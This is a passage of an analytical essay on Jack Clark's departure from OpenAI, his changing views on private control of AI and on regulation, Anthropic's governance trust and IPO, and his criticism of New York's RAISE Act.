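Clark plays no part in any of these quarrels, and Hagey does not mention him. He appears only at the end of Roose's account, typing "I love you all" into the chat during the last minutes of a company-wide video meeting in December 2020. Seven screens then went black as OpenAI removed the departing group from the call. OpenAI also cancelled their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops.

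According to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), another Chinese summary of Roose's article, the seven had already used a secret Slack group to discuss which researchers to take, where to raise money and how many chips they needed. This is further evidence that they planned the company before leaving, as Clark's January 2021 notice implied.

The two sides also negotiated over hiring, research materials and whether they could criticize each other in public. A promise not to criticize each other would explain some of Clark's silence in 2021, but it would not easily explain his silence in 2026, when Dario was telling Bloomberg that he hadn't trusted his former colleagues.

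Clark and the others agree most clearly about the people. But he stresses his interest in measuring AI systems and informing governments, which none of them gives as the main reason for the new company.

| Who, and when | Reason put first | Kind of evidence | Clark's statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2020 | More research, less product | Company notice | Broadly agree: he later labels OpenAI "an AI deployment company" |
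| Financial Times, May 2021, in Matuschak | Direction after Microsoft's investment | Two unnamed people | Silent |
| Daniela Amodei, March 2022, Future of Life Institute | A focused research bet | First-hand | Agree about the colleagues, but stress policy and measurement |
| Dario Amodei, July 2023, Fortune | Belief in scaling and safety | First-hand | Partly agree, without saying OpenAI lacked either belief |
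| Founders, December 2024, Anthropic | Duty | First-hand, speakers mostly unlabelled | He took part, but no line about duty is certainly his |
| Hagey, March 2026, in To Vima | Safety, together with power and credit | Mostly unnamed sources, some documents | Silent on the quarrels |
| Daniela Amodei, 2026, McDowell | A company built around safety and responsibility | First-hand | Agree in calling Anthropic a safety company |
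| Dario Amodei, June 2026, Business Today | Different vision, no trust | First-hand | Silent on distrust |
| Roose, September 2026, in 龙 | Distrust of Altman and Brockman | Over 150 interviews, internal messages | Silent on distrust |

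## How have Clark's views on commercial AI companies and their governance changed?

Clark has worried about private companies controlling powerful AI since at least 2023, while helping to run one. His views on what to do about it have changed more than the worry itself. In 2023 he was baffled that governments had left AI development to companies. By 2024 he was more concerned about giving governments too much power, and in 2026 he treated private development as something society has to work around. Throughout, he has recommended that governments and other outsiders measure what AI systems can do.

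### Private power in 2023

In early 2023 Clark complained that companies were being too timid. Reacting to an unreleased music-generating model, he wrote that corporations kept building incredible things and then deciding that the questions these raised were too big to be worth the risk (quoted in Willison, 2023). He said the future was "locked up in a datacenter", where small groups of people knew their own power and feared to use it. Clark belonged to one of these groups, since Anthropic took two years to release its first commercial model. His complaint would be surprising if he had left OpenAI because it was too keen on products.

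In *Import AI 321* (March 2023), Clark wrote that he rarely covered OpenAI's releases, partly because he used to work there, but made an exception for GPT-4. He called it "hard power politics rendered via computation", because one private company controlled the model and let others use it through an API. He compared it to a refinery owned by one of the early oil giants, and expected a similar political backlash. He had suggested this kind of API arrangement in 2020 as a way to handle risky capabilities, but now he was looking at how much power it left with the company.

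The phrase "giving away democracy to AGI companies" in that issue's title refers to an essay by James Phillips, a former adviser to the British prime minister. Phillips wanted Britain to buy supercomputers comparable to those of the leading US labs and to build an elite public laboratory. He calculated that one Californian lab was training a single model on at least 25 times the British state's entire computing capacity. Clark found the recommendations sensible. He added that he was perplexed that governments stood by while companies developed political power, because history suggested this would end in revolution or "a wild overreaction by the state".

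In April 2023, Clark titled an item in *Import AI 325* "The fact only companies are building AI is a danger for democracy". The item discussed an essay by Hannes Bajohr, who argued that people would increasingly form their political opinions through language models run by companies that answer only to shareholders. Clark agreed that the models would spread particular values through society. He didn't mention Anthropic in this discussion or the one about GPT-4.

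### GPT-2, five years later

In June 2024, Clark wrote in *Import AI 377* that he often says publicly that he is confused or unsure about policy, partly in reaction to people who make overconfident claims. One of his examples was "GPT2, Five Years On", his essay from two issues earlier about OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold the model.

Clark thinks OpenAI named the right misuses but got the timing and severity wrong. The fake news, impersonation and spam all arrived, but much later, with much better models, and so far they have mattered less than he expected. Probably the most disruptive use, which OpenAI had not listed, was churning out low-grade text to make money online.

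Clark traces the error to how the group imagined misuse. They had asked what "an evil OpenAI" would do with GPT-2, but hardly anyone else had OpenAI's skills. Misuse grew only when simple interfaces let ordinary people use such models. OpenAI had tested how its synthetic news compared with real news, but did not run enough experiments on the other dangers. Clark also suspects that withholding the model provoked people into building their own, and that publishing it at once would have led to fewer copies.

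Clark doubts that withholding GPT-2 could have worked for long. He took a public estimate that the model cost $50,000 to train in 2019 and an estimate of $250 for 2024, and doubled both to be conservative. The cost had therefore fallen 200-fold in five years, and he concluded that nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper so quickly. This is a good argument against trying to keep a capability scarce forever, but a weaker one against rules for the newest and most expensive models, where a regulator may only want a few years' delay.

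Clark calls policy "a ratchet". He argued that the more a proposal focuses on risk, the more power it tends to give a regulator, and that governments rarely give power back. He disagreed with proposals to license AI developers, make large open-source models harder to deploy, halt development worldwide or create new agencies that companies must satisfy before deployment. As a warning, he cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he thinks discouraged reactor building.

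Clark still recommends that governments monitor AI's capabilities and effects on society, as OpenAI had suggested when it announced GPT-2. He has since campaigned for third-party testing and more funding for NIST, the US standards agency. He also wrote that "significant regulatory actions" may be necessary if scaling continues as he expects, but he wasn't sure anyone had properly accounted for how much they would limit liberty.

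Most of the policies Clark objected to in the essay could have cost Anthropic money or taken up its time, and he didn't discuss this. But he already feared in 2023 that the state would overreact, and his doubts about how OpenAI handled GPT-2 go back to 2020, before he had a stake in Anthropic.

OpenAI published its own reassessment in March 2025, and Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, accused it of rewriting history. According to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, OpenAI said it had been cautious with GPT-2 because it expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. Brundage, who had worked on the release, replied that none of the caution rested on that idea. He said OpenAI had released the model step by step and shared what it learned, much as it says it does now. He was more worried that the post seemed to him to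 put the burden of proof on anyone with a concern, who would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, "otherwise, just keep shipping".

Clark's essay supports Brundage on the motive. He remembers looking at GPT-2 and picturing steady progress, with all the successors that OpenAI could build by scaling it up. He is closer to OpenAI on the outcome, because he thinks the danger was less urgent than they had claimed. His lesson that "strong claims demand strong evidence" is also close to the standard that Brundage dislikes.

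### Why should a private company build it?

In March 2025 Clark said that he and Anthropic would be "more forthright" that year about how fast powerful AI was arriving. In *5 Questions for Jack Clark*, Willison wrote that he tends to ignore such statements from labs that are raising money and trying to influence policy, but takes Clark more seriously because of his newsletter.

Clark described that influence himself in "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult", an essay in *Import AI 410* (2025) about people who go into policy because they think AI could end the world. He imagines a senior official who is already dealing with a war and rising prices when an earnest young person with a PhD announces that "something akin to god" will arrive in two years. Everything the official could do has drawbacks. Export controls anger a large industry, a new institute takes staff from other work, and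 a law uses up political favours. If it all succeeds, the official has prevented or delayed a disaster that few people believed would happen.

Clark is frank about companies in this essay and makes no exception for Anthropic. He compares negotiating voluntary commitments with them to making a trade deal with a superintelligence, because they have far more people on the job and all the good information. He says companies usually fight proposed laws, or at best work with lawmakers while trying to bend the rules in their own favour.

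In March 2026, Thompson asked Clark why private companies should build AI for profit if it is comparable to nuclear weapons, which the US does not let them build. After Clark's answer about a factory that makes everything, Thompson asked again for a robust defence. Clark described Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile, to test what its models understood about nuclear technology. He said some things should belong only to government, and a company's job was to identify them and work with government to remove them from its product.

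This explains how a government might supervise a private AI company, but not why the company should be private or make a profit. Clark told Thompson that society would have to "reckon with the fact that the technology comes from the private sector". That fact had perplexed him three years earlier. He may still find it dangerous and have decided it is too late to change, which would fit his comment on Odd Lots that many companies and countries are building AI anyway.

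Thompson also wondered why a company would advertise the dangers of its own product, and imagined Henry Ford predicting deaths on the road. Clark had made a similar joke in 2025, in which Ford admits that its cars might decide to run over crowds and calls this a research challenge (quoted in Willison, 2025). Clark told Thompson that the technology industry had lost people's trust by promising only good things, and that Anthropic wanted to share more of what it could see coming.

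In 2026 Anthropic made Clark Head of Public Benefit, in charge of the new Anthropic Institute, while Sarah Heck became Head of Public Policy. The institute combines the teams that test the limits of Anthropic's models, study how people use them and track their effects on the economy. It is close to what Clark has recommended since GPT-2, except that it belongs to the company. In 2020 he wanted outsiders to be able to check what AI labs told them, but the institute, however candid, is run by a co-founder.

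### Anthropic's safeguards and its growth

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the company's two main safeguards against commercial pressure. The first is its status as a public benefit corporation, but Anthropic acknowledged that this does not make directors accountable to the public. In 2023 it therefore added the second, giving a special class of shares to a Long-Term Benefit Trust of five people with no financial interest in the company. The trust would elect a growing number of directors and, within four years, a majority of the board. Anthropic expected it to concentrate on extreme events and leave ordinary commercial strategy alone. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

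The trust is also evidence that governance mattered to the founders when they left OpenAI. Anthropic wrote an earlier version of it into its first investment documents in 2021, so they were planning a check on investors within months of leaving OpenAI, where Dario Amodei had reportedly fought to deny Microsoft a veto. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI the same winter as the founders, was one of the first trustees. Nothing shows what part Clark had in designing the trust.

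In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. With commitments that large, Anthropic can't easily stop selling. Clark has helped build this business since leaving OpenAI, so his career fits better with Dario Amodei's claim that the objection was to how OpenAI went about commercial AI than with an objection to commercial AI as such.

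The stock market listing changes who controls Anthropic. In its October 2026 filing, the company confirms that the trust's directors will form a majority of the board. But it will also give a company owned by the seven co-founders a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that, together with the employees, they can overrule the trust. This arrangement protects Anthropic from outside shareholders, but not from its founders, whose stakes are worth billions of dollars each. As a co-founder, Clark now holds part of the private power he wrote about in 2023.

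Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Anthropic has since announced Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, as a trustee, which fits that description. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors may discount the stock because of the company's duty to the public. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else.

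### The critics, and New York's RAISE Act

Anthropic's critics argue that its founders helped start the race they warn about by building GPT-3 and then setting up another competitor. They add that Anthropic pushed the frontier of AI capabilities with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, though early investors, including Dustin Moskovitz, had understood that it would not. Some employees have replied that holding back was a tendency and never a formal policy. The filing supports the critics. Mowshowitz reads it as showing that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

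The critics also accuse Anthropic of lobbying against the kind of regulation it says the world needs. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which required large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Clark wrote on X that its definitions were too broad, that 72 hours was too short for reporting incidents, and that developers might get no chance to correct a problem before enforcement. He added that the bill appeared to allow multi-million dollar fines for minor, technical violations, which he called a real risk to smaller companies. Some critics accuse Clark of lying about the risk to smaller companies. TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters* reports that remark and notes that Anthropic had not taken an official position on the bill.

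The claim was wrong in any ordinary sense of "smaller". The New York State Legislature's bill, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered only developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. A model derived from a bigger one could count even if it cost as little as $5 million, but its developer still had to pass the $100 million total. A small company could come under the bill only by acquiring full rights to another developer's frontier model.

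Clark was partly right about the fines. They could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, with no exemption for technical breaches, but the amount depended on severity. His other complaints were more accurate, since the New York State Legislature did set a 72-hour deadline and gave developers no period to correct a breach.

Clark wrote that Anthropic had given feedback on the bill, so he had good reason to know its main threshold, but he may have been careless rather than dishonest. Either way, the claim had some influence. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* cited him to support the worry that the law would catch smaller developers. The claim is uncomfortable to read beside his essay from the same year about companies bending the rules.

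Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December. The New York State Legislature's amended text defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million. California's law uses the same threshold, and neither law applies to small developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

### The race to the top

Anthropic tells its critics that it can do more good as a strong competitor than by staying out of the market. It argues that its safety research needs frontier models, which commercial success helps pay for. It also argues that only if it is a viable company can it start a "race to the top", in which its safe practices would put pressure on rivals to adopt them too. There is some evidence for this, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar safety policies after Anthropic released its own in 2023.

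By contrast, Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, argues in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* that reasonable companies lose out in the market when competitors skip safety steps and get there first.

For Anthropic to be right, customers, employees or governments must reward careful companies enough to cover the cost of their care. Rivals must copy the expensive practices as well as the published policies. The improvement in rivals' behaviour must also outweigh the extra speed caused by adding another strong competitor. One founder raised doubts about this last condition when arguing for a nonprofit. The similar safety policies show that rivals will copy a document, but they provide little evidence about the other conditions.

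A law could achieve some of this directly by requiring every large developer to do what the careful ones already do. That makes Clark's criticism of the RAISE Act harder to reconcile with the argument. His fear of the ratchet is a reason to be wary of licences and new agencies, but the bill he criticized created neither. It banned companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its other requirements were mostly safety plans, test records and incident reports, which are close to the monitoring he has recommended since 2019.
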